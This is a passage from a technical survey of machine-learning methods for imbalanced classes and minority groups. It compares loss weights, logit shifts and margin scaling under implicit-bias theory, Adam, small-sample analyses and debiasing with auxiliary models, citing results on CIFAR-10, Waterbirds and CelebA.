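The weights and the shift both lose their effect, because each creates a constant difference between the two margins while the margins keep growing. Late in training, the shift still moves the boundary about twice as far as the weights do. The weights produce a difference of log 19 and the shift produces 2·log 19, because the shift lowers the rare example's margin in the loss and also raises the common one's.

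The choice of weights can still affect the speed of convergence. Xu and colleagues bound the distance from the max-margin direction by a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and the weights lie between 1/M and M before being rescaled to sum to one. D measures how far the weights are from the support vectors' coefficients in the max-margin solution. Giving more weight to examples near the final boundary can therefore speed up training, but it does not change the boundary that training converges to.

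If only part of the data is separable, the loss weights still partly determine the solution. Xu and colleagues split the data into the largest separable subset and the rest. In the directions spanned by the rest, training converges to a finite solution that depends on the loss weights, while in the remaining directions it approaches a max-margin solution that doesn't depend on them.

### Logit scaling and the combined loss

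Kini and colleagues combine all three corrections in what they call the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

loss = ω_y · log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y·m))

where ω_y is a weight, ι_y is the handicap that an additive shift gives the true label, and Δ_y is a multiplier on the margin. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear model on separable data. They minimise the loss with ‖w‖ limited to some value R and then let R grow. The direction of the minimiser converges to the solution of a cost-sensitive SVM, the shortest w for which

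- every minority example has a margin of at least δ
- every majority example has a margin of at least 1

with δ = Δ_majority/Δ_minority. The weights ω and offsets ι do not appear in the solution. If the minority multiplier is 1/3 and the majority multiplier is 1, the nearest minority examples get three times the margin of the nearest majority examples. In the tiny example this puts the boundary at −0.50.

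The multiplier still has an effect after long training because it scales the growing margin inside the exponential. A factor of 1/3 turns exp(−m) into exp(−m/3), so a minority example needs three times the margin of a majority example for this term to become equally small. That ratio stays the same however large the margins grow.

However, scaling puts the minority at a disadvantage early in training. With all logits at zero, a multiplier of 1/3 acts like a loss weight of 1/3, so the boundary in the table starts at +0.50, on the wrong side. An additive handicap corrects this by increasing the minority's initial influence, and it doesn't change the limit. In a simulation by Kini and colleagues, the combined loss reached a low balanced error orders of magnitude sooner than scaling alone.

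The same loss can give every combination of class and group its own weight, offset and multiplier. When the multipliers depend only on the group, the limit is an SVM that requires different margins for different groups. The multipliers could then give waterbirds on land a larger margin than waterbirds on water, which class multipliers cannot do.

### Does scaling work with two classes?

Mor and Carmon dispute part of this account, saying that "class-dependent temperature", the class-based form of scaling, has no effect when there are only two classes. Both claims are correct because they concern different formulas. Kini and colleagues use a label-based loss for two classes, but their softmax formula for many classes is class-based and does not reduce to that loss when there are two classes.

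A short calculation shows why the class-based factors cancel. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the scaled gap

g = Δ₁f₁ − Δ₂f₂

and examples of class 1 get the loss log(1 + exp(−g)) while those of class 2 get log(1 + exp(g)). This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to g, so g approaches the max-margin classifier. If training starts from zero, f₁ and f₂ are always multiples of g with opposite signs. The prediction, which compares f₁ with f₂, therefore has the same boundary as g. The factors change only the effective learning rate.

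With three or more classes, class-based factors do move the boundary, but they no longer guarantee zero training error. Suppose the true class has a logit of 2 and a factor of 1, while a rare class has a logit of 3 and a factor of 1/4. The loss multiplies each logit by its factor, so the true class has the higher value there, 2 against 0.75. Prediction uses the logits without the factors, so the model wrongly predicts the rare class, 3 against 2. Mor and Carmon also construct imbalanced problems with at least three classes where the worst-class error stays close to one half under class-based scaling and close to zero under well-tuned label-based scaling.

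*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) also uses label-based scaling. It multiplies each example's margin by a group factor f_g, so the required margin is 1/f_g. For two classes, a bound on the worst-class error suggests factors proportional to the square root of class size. A class that is 19 times smaller would then get a margin √19 = 4.36 times as large. In the paper's tests with an imbalance of 1 to 100, the best exponent on class size was near one half, consistent with the bound.

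With ten classes, though, Lu and colleagues got better results from class-based scaling. They made five of the classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 100 times rarer than the other five. Worst-class accuracy was 21.5% without scaling, 25.9% with label-based factors and 57.2% with class-based ones. The constructed failures therefore show that class-based scaling can do badly for particular combinations of class size and difficulty, but they are little evidence of how it does on average. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, class-based scaling did about as well as label-based scaling but was more sensitive to tuning. It also failed to reach zero training error, as their theory predicts.

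### Shifts that grow with the weights

An additive shift can survive too, if it grows as fast as the margins. Suppose example i has a handicap of k_i‖w‖ instead of a fixed h_i. The loss for a large margin is then close to

exp(k_i‖w‖ − m_i) = exp(−‖w‖·(d_i − k_i))

As ‖w‖ grows, the example with the smallest d_i − k_i dominates. Training therefore favours the direction that makes the smallest d_i − k_i as large as possible. Written as a constraint, each example needs

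m_i ≥ 1 + k_i‖w‖

With a fixed handicap, the corresponding quantity is d_i − h_i/‖w‖. The second term goes to zero as ‖w‖ grows, so the effect of the shift fades over long training.

In the tiny example, giving the rare example k = 0.89 and the common one k = 0 puts the boundary at −0.50, as does scaling by 1/3. Only differences in k matter, since subtracting the same number from every distance does not change which direction is best. If the handicap k exceeds 1.41, no boundary in this example satisfies both constraints, so the loss cannot reach zero. With a negative k, which is a head start, the loss can go to zero while the example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, by a distance of up to |k|.

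*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) claims that logit shifts change the end point of training, while loss weights change only the path. It supports this with a small experiment in which the shift is proportional to ‖w‖, and the claim is correct for that kind of shift. But the training method it proposes adds the log-probabilities of an auxiliary model, which have a fixed size. On separable data with a linear model and no regularisation, the effect of these offsets fades just as the effect of loss weights does. Any lasting benefit of such a method must come from something else, such as regularisation, a change in the learned features, or stopping training before the effect fades.

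### Ways to make weights count again

Fading requires separable data, an exponential tail and logits that grow without limit. Regularisation removes the last condition, because a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum. Soudry and colleagues note that this minimum is generally not the max-margin classifier. In the tiny example, adding the penalty to the summed loss with λ = 0.01 leaves the boundary at −0.27 with loss reweighting and −0.62 with the fixed shift, however long training lasts. With λ = 0.000001, the boundaries are at −0.11 and −0.24, so a very weak penalty preserves little of either correction.

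Penalties on the logits also keep them from growing without limit. The best-known is label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a value such as 0.99. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* that such penalties give each example's logit a finite target, so training gathers the logits around that target instead of maximising the smallest margin.

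Weights and fixed shifts have different effects here. If the model is flexible enough to give every example exactly its target, weights don't change the solution, because every term of the loss is at its own minimum and multiplying one of them by 19 doesn't move that minimum. A fixed shift changes the target itself. With target probabilities of 0.99, the margin inside the loss settles at 4.60. After the shifts of +2.94 and −2.94, the actual margins are 7.54 for the rare example and 1.65 for the common one. The boundary ends at −0.64 under the shift and at 0 under weights. The common claim therefore also holds for a fixed shift when the targets are finite and the model can meet all of them.

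Narasimhan and Menon, in *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, prove a related result for general costs. Their method handles goals such as maximising the recall of the worst class, recall being the share of its examples that the model finds. It turns such a goal into a series of problems with a table of rewards G, where G_yi is the reward for predicting class i when the true class is y. A natural weighted loss is

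−Σ_i G_yi · log p_i

If the model can fit each training example freely, it learns p_i = G_yi/Σ_j G_yj. Multiplying a row of the reward table G by ten, to emphasise one true class, does not change these probabilities, but multiplying a column by ten does if the table has rewards off the diagonal. In the authors' experience, weights usually work for controlling how often the model predicts a class, but work poorly for improving accuracy on that class.

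Narasimhan and Menon replace the weights with offsets. When only correct predictions earn a reward, the loss subtracts log G_yy from the logit of class y, following the correspondence between weights and shifts. They also construct consistent losses for tables with rewards off the diagonal. In one test, they trained a 56-layer network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave extra weight to aeroplanes. All versions reached almost zero training error, but the weights barely changed the weighted test accuracy, while the offsets improved it substantially. This result is compatible with the theorem of Kini and colleagues, which describes a linear model's limit, because a network can fit all its labels long before that limit, while a fixed shift still has a sizeable effect.

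Wang and colleagues keep the loss weights and change the tail of the loss. Above a chosen margin, their loss falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. With a tail of 1/m^α, a weight satisfies

w/m^α = 1/(m/w^(1/α))^α

so it divides the margin by w^(1/α) instead of subtracting log w from it. A weight then works like logit scaling and does not fade. The limit direction minimises Σ w_i/d_i^α over all examples, so distant examples continue to count. With α = 1 and a weight of 19, the boundary in the tiny example ends at −0.45.

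The best weights are much larger than the usual ones. In an analysis with many more dimensions than examples, Wang and colleagues use a minority weight close to τ³, where τ is the ratio of majority to minority examples. For a 5% minority, that is 19³ = 6,859. The cube arises because examples in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so with α = 1 each one contributes to w in proportion to the cube root of its weight. A class with 1/19 as many examples needs 19 times the contribution from each. With such weights, the error on balanced test data goes to zero as the sample grows. If the correction fades and training ends at the max-margin classifier, the error is at least 1/8.

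### Deep networks

Part of this theory carries over to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L. Networks with L layers, ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and no biases are homogeneous. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that any direction to which gradient descent converges on such a network satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin (as recounted in *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi, 2026). That direction may not give the largest margin, because the problem is no longer convex and several directions can satisfy the conditions. Lu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for label-based scaling, where the scaling factors set the margins that the conditions require.

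How fast a shift must grow to last through training also depends on the network's depth. Logits in an L-layer homogeneous network grow as ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all parameters. With two or more layers, a shift proportional to ‖θ‖ would therefore become negligible relative to the logits, and only a shift that grows as ‖θ‖^L could last.

These results describe the margin per unit of parameter length, not the distance between an image and the boundary or the features the network learns. Most practical networks also have biases, and training usually ends long before a quantity converging at a rate of 1/log t gets close to its limit. The theory is therefore good evidence that the effects of weights and fixed shifts weaken as logits grow, but it cannot predict how much of either effect remains when training stops.

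### How Adam changes the margin

Adam, a widely used alternative to gradient descent, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. When every step uses the whole training set and the learning rate decreases suitably, Adam behaves almost as if only the sign of each gradient mattered. It then maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest single weight, called the max-norm margin, rather than to the Euclidean length ‖w‖. Repeating an example does not change this margin either, so by the same argument as before, whole-number loss weights do not affect the solution Adam approaches.

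Adam also adds a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid division by zero. When the gradients become smaller than ε, the steps become roughly proportional to them, and the direction eventually moves to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the steps become proportional to the gradients after a time of order (log(1/ε))², which is about 340, up to a constant factor, for the common default ε = 10⁻⁸. The classifier is then still close to the max-norm solution. Reaching a chosen Euclidean margin takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million at that default. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the time to reach that margin grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

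Batch size also affects which classifier Adam converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) set Adam's ε to zero and use one example per step. They construct datasets on which this per-sample Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier, while full-batch Adam converges to the max-norm classifier. On other datasets, per-sample Adam approaches a margin whose definition depends on the data. Gradient descent reaches the Euclidean solution with any batch size.

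In deep networks, Adam may not maximise any fixed margin. Gronich and Vardi study a continuous-time version of Adam with ε = 0 on homogeneous networks. If the learning rate falls fast enough, this version favours the max-norm margin. If the rate is constant and the network has more than two layers, each run favours a weighted Euclidean margin, where each parameter's weighting depends on the path of training. For deep linear networks, they prove that no single squared norm can describe the results of all runs.

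This weakens the argument that a correction must lose its effect because it changes only the path training takes. Loss weights and fixed shifts change the early gradients, so under Adam they could have a lasting effect on the margin that training later maximises. Gronich and Vardi analyse an uncorrected loss, so their theorems do not establish whether such an effect would help the minority. AdamW, the common variant with weight decay, avoids unlimited growth. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that its limit points satisfy the conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest parameter. The logits then stay finite, and both loss weights and fixed shifts can continue to affect the result.

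## Theory for small samples and limited training time

The theory so far assumes that either the amount of data or the training time grows without limit. In practice, a rare class may have only five examples, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. With so few examples, even a boundary that fits the training data perfectly can do badly on new data. A correction that would eventually fade with more training may still have an effect when training stops.

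### How common examples drown out a rare class

Mor and Carmon calculate the test error of the max-margin classifier in a model simple enough to solve. Each class has a centre in a space of d dimensions, and an example is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/d in every coordinate. The centres are at right angles to one another. The squared length of class y's centre is a_y/√d, where a_y is the strength of the class's signal, so each example is mostly noise when d is large. The theory fixes the number of training examples and lets d grow.

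In so many dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly orthogonal to the noise in any other. Fitting one example therefore hardly helps to fit another, so every example becomes a support vector, and all examples of a class contribute equally. If the model has no bias, the weight vector that separates a rare class y from a common class k is the sum of y's examples minus the sum of k's examples.

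Now take a new example of the rare class. The n_y rare training examples all contain the same centre, which adds a signal of a_y·n_y/√d to the new example's margin. The noise in all n_y + n_k training examples adds a random error with a standard deviation of √(n_y + n_k)/√d. The common class therefore gets the higher logit with probability

Q(a_y·n_y / √(n_y + n_k))

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With 5 rare examples of strength 0.5 and 200 common ones, this is Q(0.17), or 43%. More common examples would push the error towards 50%, because they bring noise and no information about the rare class. Deleting 195 of the 200 would lower it to 21%.

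A learned bias makes the error on rare classes worse. The bias is the same for every example, so the contributions of the 200 common examples add up. The common class's bias exceeds the rare class's by (n_k − n_y)/(N + ρ), where N is the total number of examples and ρ measures how strongly training discourages a large bias. This difference doesn't shrink as d grows, but the signal and the noise both shrink as 1/√d. As d goes to infinity, the bias therefore determines every prediction, and the error on the rarest class reaches 100%, however mild the imbalance.

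### How large a post-hoc shift should be

A post-hoc shift can remove this bias. When all classes have equally strong signals, the best offset for class y approaches n_y/(N + ρ) as d grows. This offset is proportional to the class size, whereas the usual rule makes it proportional to the logarithm of the size. Tuning a single multiplier cannot turn one rule into the other. For classes of 5, 50 and 500 examples, the logarithms are evenly spaced, 2.3 apart, but the gap from 50 to 500 is ten times the gap from 5 to 50.

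A logarithmic shift correctly converts probabilities from one base rate to another, but the logits of a max-margin classifier are not log-probabilities, so the shift must instead cancel a bias that grew in proportion to class size. Without a learned bias, the best offset is much smaller, about a_y·n_y/(2√d), but still proportional to class size when the signals are equal.

Label-based scaling changes the weight vector because it multiplies each class's sum of examples by the margin required for that class. The best margins are proportional to 1/n_y if the model learns a bias and to 1/(a_y·n_y) if it doesn't. Lu and colleagues' bound had suggested a weaker dependence on class size, through its square root.

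Mor and Carmon's formulas give the worst-class errors below for two classes, with 5 rare examples of strength 0.5 and 200 common ones. Plain training and the post-hoc shift use no bias, and the other corrections use their best settings.

| Signal of common class | Plain training | Post-hoc shift | Scaling, no bias | Scaling with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (stronger than rare) | 43.1% | below 0.1% | 13.2% | 3.9% |
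| 0.5 (equal) | 43.1% | below 0.1% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 (weaker than rare) | 43.1% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 25.4% |

The shift does so well in the first two rows because it keeps a weight vector made mostly of common examples. Two hundred examples are enough to describe the common class accurately, and an input that fits this description badly must belong to the rare class. Scaling gives the five rare examples much more influence, which also adds more of their noise. In the last row, the common class's signal is so weak that the benefit of the rare class's clear signal outweighs the extra noise.

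Mor and Carmon prove that the best shift is at least as good as the best scaling when all classes have equally strong signals. For unequal signals, they compared the two only numerically. The shift nearly always did better when common classes had the stronger signals, and scaling usually did better when rare classes did. The shift they used was tuned for equal signals, so these results somewhat understate what shifts can do. Their formulas also imply that deleting common examples, which helps plain training, never helps when scaling is optimally tuned.

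These results concern rare classes and don't apply to minority groups. According to Mor and Carmon, Wald and colleagues proved in 2022 that in similar Gaussian models with a spurious attribute, no method that fits the training data perfectly can generalise well. Mor and Carmon find no such barrier for rare classes.

### Where the theory and the tests disagree

Simulations in 100,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. Mor and Carmon then tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 500 examples per class. They trained a kernel classifier, which separates the classes with a curved boundary, on CLIP features of the images. Much of the theory held. Plain training had a high worst-class error, especially with a bias, and the best settings for the shift and for label-based scaling were close to the predicted ones. Class-based scaling performed badly.

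The results only partly matched the theory when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned all of CLIP. A post-hoc shift proportional to class size was slightly better than the logarithmic one with ten classes, but worse in two versions with fewer classes and sharper imbalance. The theory also doesn't predict the good result mentioned earlier for class-based scaling in this test. Mor and Carmon suggest that this is because the theory assumes endless training on fixed features, while fine-tuning was short and changed the features. The linear rule is therefore best supported for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly on fixed features.

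### Which distinctions a model learns first

The effect of short training depends on how quickly the direction of the weights settles. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studies this for a linear model with an exponential loss. Full convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow, but rough alignment comes much sooner. For inputs of length at most 1 and a largest achievable margin of γ, the paper guarantees this early alignment only up to a cosine of roughly √γ between the weights and the max-margin direction. With γ = 0.04, that is a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees, so a correction could still move the boundary considerably.

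*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* analyses what loss weights do in this early period, when the model is also learning its features. Its small model replaces the network's features with one freely adjustable vector per example. The last layer multiplies the matrix of these vectors, H, by a weight matrix W to give the logits WH. Training minimises the squared distance between the logits and the centred labels. With four classes, an example's centred label is 3/4 in its own class's position and −1/4 in the other three.

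Suppose two classes are common and two are rare, and each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. The label matrix then splits into three independent patterns, which separate the common classes from each other, the common classes from the rare ones, and the rare classes from each other. Each pattern has a singular value σ_i, which measures its size in the data. If each rare class has one example, the three values are √R, √((R+1)/2) and 1.

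Starting from very small weights, the model learns each pattern abruptly, at a time

T_i = 1/(σ_i·λ_i)

where λ_i is the effective loss weight on that pattern, equal to 1 in plain training. The unit of time is the logarithm of one over the initial size of the weights. If loss weights are proportional to one over the square root of class frequency, λ_i takes the values √((R+1)/R), (√R+1)/√(R+1) and √(R+1). For R = 10, the times are as follows.

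| Distinction | σ | Time, plain training | λ | Time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common from common | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Common from rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Rare from rare | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.30 |

Plain training takes 3.2 times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones, and this ratio grows as √R. With the weights, the last distinction is learned only 13% later than the first, and the delay never exceeds 41%, however large R is. A small network trained on MNIST digits learns in a similar order.

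The square root arises because the model has two layers. In each step, the last layer receives a gradient contribution from every example in a class of n examples, while each feature vector receives one only from its own example. Together they grow at a rate set by the geometric mean of n and 1, which is √n. A loss weight of w multiplies both contributions, and therefore the rate, so w = 1/√n equalises the classes. Weights of 1/n would overcorrect here. For R = 10, the model would take 3.2 times as long to learn to tell common classes apart as to tell rare classes apart.

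Training with or without loss reweighting ends at the same logits because the model can match every label exactly. Reweighting therefore helps only if training stops before unweighted training has learned the rare classes. The result also depends on freely adjustable features, squared loss and initial model weights aligned with the three patterns, although simulations from small random weights behaved similarly. It covers only how fast the model fits its training labels, so it doesn't establish how well the model classifies new examples of a rare class.

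### Weights when only the last layer is retrained

A network can learn useful features and still have a last layer that favours the common classes. Keeping the features and retraining only the last layer on new data can fix this with little compute. When the number of examples n is larger than the number of features d but of the same order, the layer often cannot separate the data, so loss weights still have an effect, but there is too little data for the unlimited-data formula to be exact.

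Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for this case. They assume squared loss and two Gaussian classes with equal, spherical spread, and let d and n grow in a fixed ratio. The weight on rare examples, relative to common ones, that equalises the two error rates simplifies to

(n_common − d/2) / (n_rare − d/2)

With unlimited data, d/2 is negligible and the weight is the usual ratio of class sizes. With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the weight is 700/100 = 7 instead of 800/200 = 4. The extra weight is necessary because the layer fits part of the noise in its training examples, which makes its errors smaller on those examples than on new data. This effect is strongest for the rare class.

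For those class sizes, with each class centre one standard deviation from the midpoint, the theory gives these errors.

| Correction | Error, rare class | Error, common class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 6.5% |
| Weight of 4 | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Weight of 7 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Deleting 600 common examples | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Post-hoc shift | 21.7% | 21.7% |

Stromberg and colleagues don't study the post-hoc shift, but their solution for the unweighted model also gives the shift's error if the threshold is set where the two errors are equal. The shift does slightly better than the best weight. This agrees with the earlier result that when the linear model has the right form, as it does here, weights only add noise.

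The formula requires more than one rare example for every two features. For a 5% minority and 512 features, that means more than 256 rare examples, or 5,120 in total. With fewer, no finite weight equalises the errors, and the rare class always has the higher error. The proof that the formula minimises the worst-class error also assumes that raising a class's weight always lowers its error and raises the other's. In simulations, this assumption failed when the classes were very far apart. The formula then overcorrected, but all the errors were tiny.

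Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34, a standard image network, with as few as 20 examples. The task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 21% of the people have it. The last layer had 256 features, far too many for the formula, but three combinations of them held 99% of the variance, so the researchers set d = 3. With 20 examples, the formula then gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight had a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are nearly equal, and neither was the best in the test. These results give some support for increasing the weight, but the size of the increase depends on a rough count of the useful features.

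### A bound for weights and shifts together

The results above give exact errors for particular models of the data. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* takes the opposite approach, with an upper bound that holds for any data. It assumes that the logits and the loss are bounded and that the complexity of the model class, meaning its capacity to fit random labels, falls as 1/√N. For weights w_y and a class-level shift, the bound on the balanced loss has the form

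training-loss term + K · Σ_y w_y · √π_y · (1 − p_y)

Here π_y is the share of class y, and p_y is roughly the lowest probability that the shifted model gives the true label among the training examples of class y. K grows as the model gets more complex and as the rarest class gets smaller. The weights act on the imbalance in √π_y, and the shift acts on the imbalance in p_y.

The 2023 paper uses the bound to explain why weights often work better when they are introduced later in training. Heavy weights from the first step make it harder for the model to fit the common classes, so p_y stays low for them. Training without weights first lets the model fit the common classes before the weights shift training toward the rare ones. On CIFAR-10 with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, deferred weights raised balanced accuracy from 71.5% to 75.8%.

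This does not necessarily contradict the small model of learning times, in which weights help early, because that model describes when a network learns the rare classes, not which schedule gives the best final accuracy. The model also used the milder square-root weights, and its features could always adjust to fit every example.

The paper also argues that weights combine well with additive shifts but conflict with logit scaling. On a version of CIFAR-100 where half the classes were 100 times rarer than the others, deferred weights lowered the accuracy of the combined loss of Kini and colleagues from 46.2% to 44.0%. Removing the scaling when the weights were introduced raised it to 46.8%. But on the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, deferred weights raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.2% even with scaling.

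The bound explains this conflict less well than the paper suggests. The paper argues that the multipliers β_y weaken the effect of the weights w_y because the multipliers grow with class size while the weights shrink. But the bound multiplies w_y by √(β_y² + (∑_{j≠y} β_j)²), which can be larger for rarer classes. With multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, this factor is 1.17 for the most common class and 1.50 for the rarest, so it would strengthen the effect of the weights.

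### Shifts aimed at the worst class

Class size is an imperfect guide to which classes a model will classify poorly. In *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, Choi and Seo (2025) report an example from CIFAR-10 in which five of the ten classes are 100 times rarer than the rest. Training with a class-level shift reached an average accuracy of 60.9% on the rare classes but only 41.7% on the worst one. Their method chooses the shift by performance rather than class size. It trains the model for the test-time class frequencies that would make its error as high as possible.

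If π_y is the training share of class y and q_y its share under the adversary, the offset is

τ · (log π_y − log q_y)

When all the q_y are equal, this reduces to the ordinary class-level shift. If a class makes up 1% of the training data but 30% under the adversary's frequencies, its offset with τ = 1 is log(0.01/0.3) = −3.4. Choi and Seo prove that this shift gives the best classifier for the adversary's frequencies if the network learns the exact class probabilities. Under the same assumption, weights of q_y/π_y would also give the best classifier, because of the correspondence between weights and shifts.

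The adversary's frequencies change during training. Choi and Seo set aside part of the training data to measure errors, because a large network makes almost no errors on the data it trains on. At each step they find the M classes with the highest error on the held-out part and move the frequencies a fraction of the way towards those classes. With ten equal classes, M = 1 and a fraction of 0.1, the worst class's share rises from 10% to 19% and each of the others falls to 9%. At the end, they fine-tune the model on all the data with the final frequencies.

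This update needs only the ranking of the classes, which is easier to estimate than their error rates. For one realistic set of error rates, with M = 3, Choi and Seo calculate that 16 held-out examples per class are enough for the update to include the true worst class more than 99% of the time. This calculation relies on the worst class having a much higher error rate than most of the others. Their convergence proof also assumes that each training step finds the best model for the current frequencies, which real training only approximates.

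Choi and Seo also adapt the unified bound to argue that their shift generalises better than weights. For the class with π_y = 1% and q_y = 30%, the factor in the bound is √π_y = 0.1 under the shift and q_y/√π_y = 3 under weights. But the ratio of these factors is 30, which is the weight on that class. The bound under weights limits the weighted loss, and multiplying a loss by 30 multiplies its bound by 30 without adding errors. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the shifted model makes fewer mistakes.

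## Using a prior for each example when groups are unlabelled

Correcting for class frequencies requires only class labels, but correcting for minority groups also requires knowing each example's group, such as whether a waterbird appears on land. If nobody has labelled the backgrounds, the predictions and errors of an auxiliary model can substitute for the missing labels. Training can then give more weight to the examples that the auxiliary model misclassified, or add the logarithm of a prior estimated from its predictions to the main model's logits.

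### Getting an auxiliary model to make the right mistakes

An ordinary network is a poor auxiliary model for its own training data because it eventually memorises the exceptions and makes no errors. *Just Train Twice* therefore stops training the auxiliary model early. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when that model trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data).

Other methods use predictions on held-out data, where memorisation doesn't help. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) trains the first model fully, on 80% of the data, and uses its predictions on the other 20%. The memorization-aware training of Bayat and colleagues trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and uses each network's predictions on the other half.

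A third approach changes the loss so that the auxiliary model learns little from exceptions. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses the generalised cross-entropy (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the true label. Its gradient is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 4%. This shifts learning towards examples the model already gets right, which makes the model more biased. Liu and colleagues use the same loss.

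The auxiliary model can also have little capacity to begin with. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) first trains a network on the images without labels, then fits only a linear classifier to its features. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) builds a "bias-only" model by hand, which requires knowing the bias in advance. For language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the bias-only model uses only features such as the share of words the two sentences have in common.

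Except for the hand-built model, these methods assume that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the genuine feature. Nam and colleagues tested this with coloured digits, where the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to recognise colours on the same biased images lost almost no accuracy. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) similarly reports that a model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, but a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

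### Turning errors into weights

*Just Train Twice* puts every training example that the first model misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a new model with weight λ on these examples and 1 on all others. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported rates imply that the set had about 260 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the errors came from waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class.

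This crude set still changes the balance a lot. With λ = 50, landbirds on land would outweigh waterbirds on land by about 1.5 to 1 instead of 62 to 1. The choice of individual images seems to matter little, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points when the researchers replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group.

Learning from Failure trains both models at the same time and updates the weights as they learn. The weight on an example is

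loss of biased model / (loss of biased model + loss of main model)

Suppose the main model gives every true label a probability of 0.5. An example then has a weight of 0.87 if the biased model gives its true label a probability of 0.01, and a weight of 0.014 if the biased model gives it 0.99. The first weight is about 61 times the second. Once the main model gives both true labels a probability of 0.99, the weights are 0.998 and 0.5, and the ratio falls to 2. The correction is therefore strongest early in training.

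Automatic feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on the held-out 20%. If p̂ is the probability that the first model gives the true label, the weight is proportional to

exp(−γ·p̂) / (number of held-out examples in the class)

Within a class, the largest possible ratio of weights is exp(γ), so with γ = 0 only the class weights remain. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that γ = 4.4, which allows a ratio of 81, gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. They also penalise the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one. This limits the damage to majority groups and keeps the solution finite, so the weights can have a lasting effect.

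Focal loss needs no auxiliary model, since its factor (1 − p)^γ uses the main model's probability. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.98. Early on, when the model relies on the spurious attribute, this favours minority examples. But the hard examples change as the model learns, which may be a disadvantage. In a variant of *Just Train Twice* that recomputed the error set from the main model's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) nevertheless proposes focal loss for removing spurious correlations.

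### Deriving the shift from group frequencies

The logit correction of Liu and colleagues aims at group-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies of all groups, each counting equally. Let P(y,a) be the frequency of label y together with attribute a. By Bayes' rule, predicting y at input x adds an amount proportional to P(y,a|x)/P(y,a) to the accuracy of group (y,a). The best prediction is therefore the label with the largest value of

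Σ_a P(y,a|x) / P(y,a)

Now assume that each input has exactly one attribute value, a_x, which the input itself determines. Only one term of the sum remains, and its logarithm is

log P(y|x) − log P(y,a_x)

A fully flexible model learns exactly these logits, up to a constant, if the training loss adds log P(y,a_x) to the logit of each class y. The shifted loss is then Fisher consistent for group-balanced accuracy. For example, suppose plain training gives a photograph with a land background a 5% probability of "waterbird". Correcting for the group counts multiplies the odds by 3,498/56, or about 62, which raises the probability to 77%.

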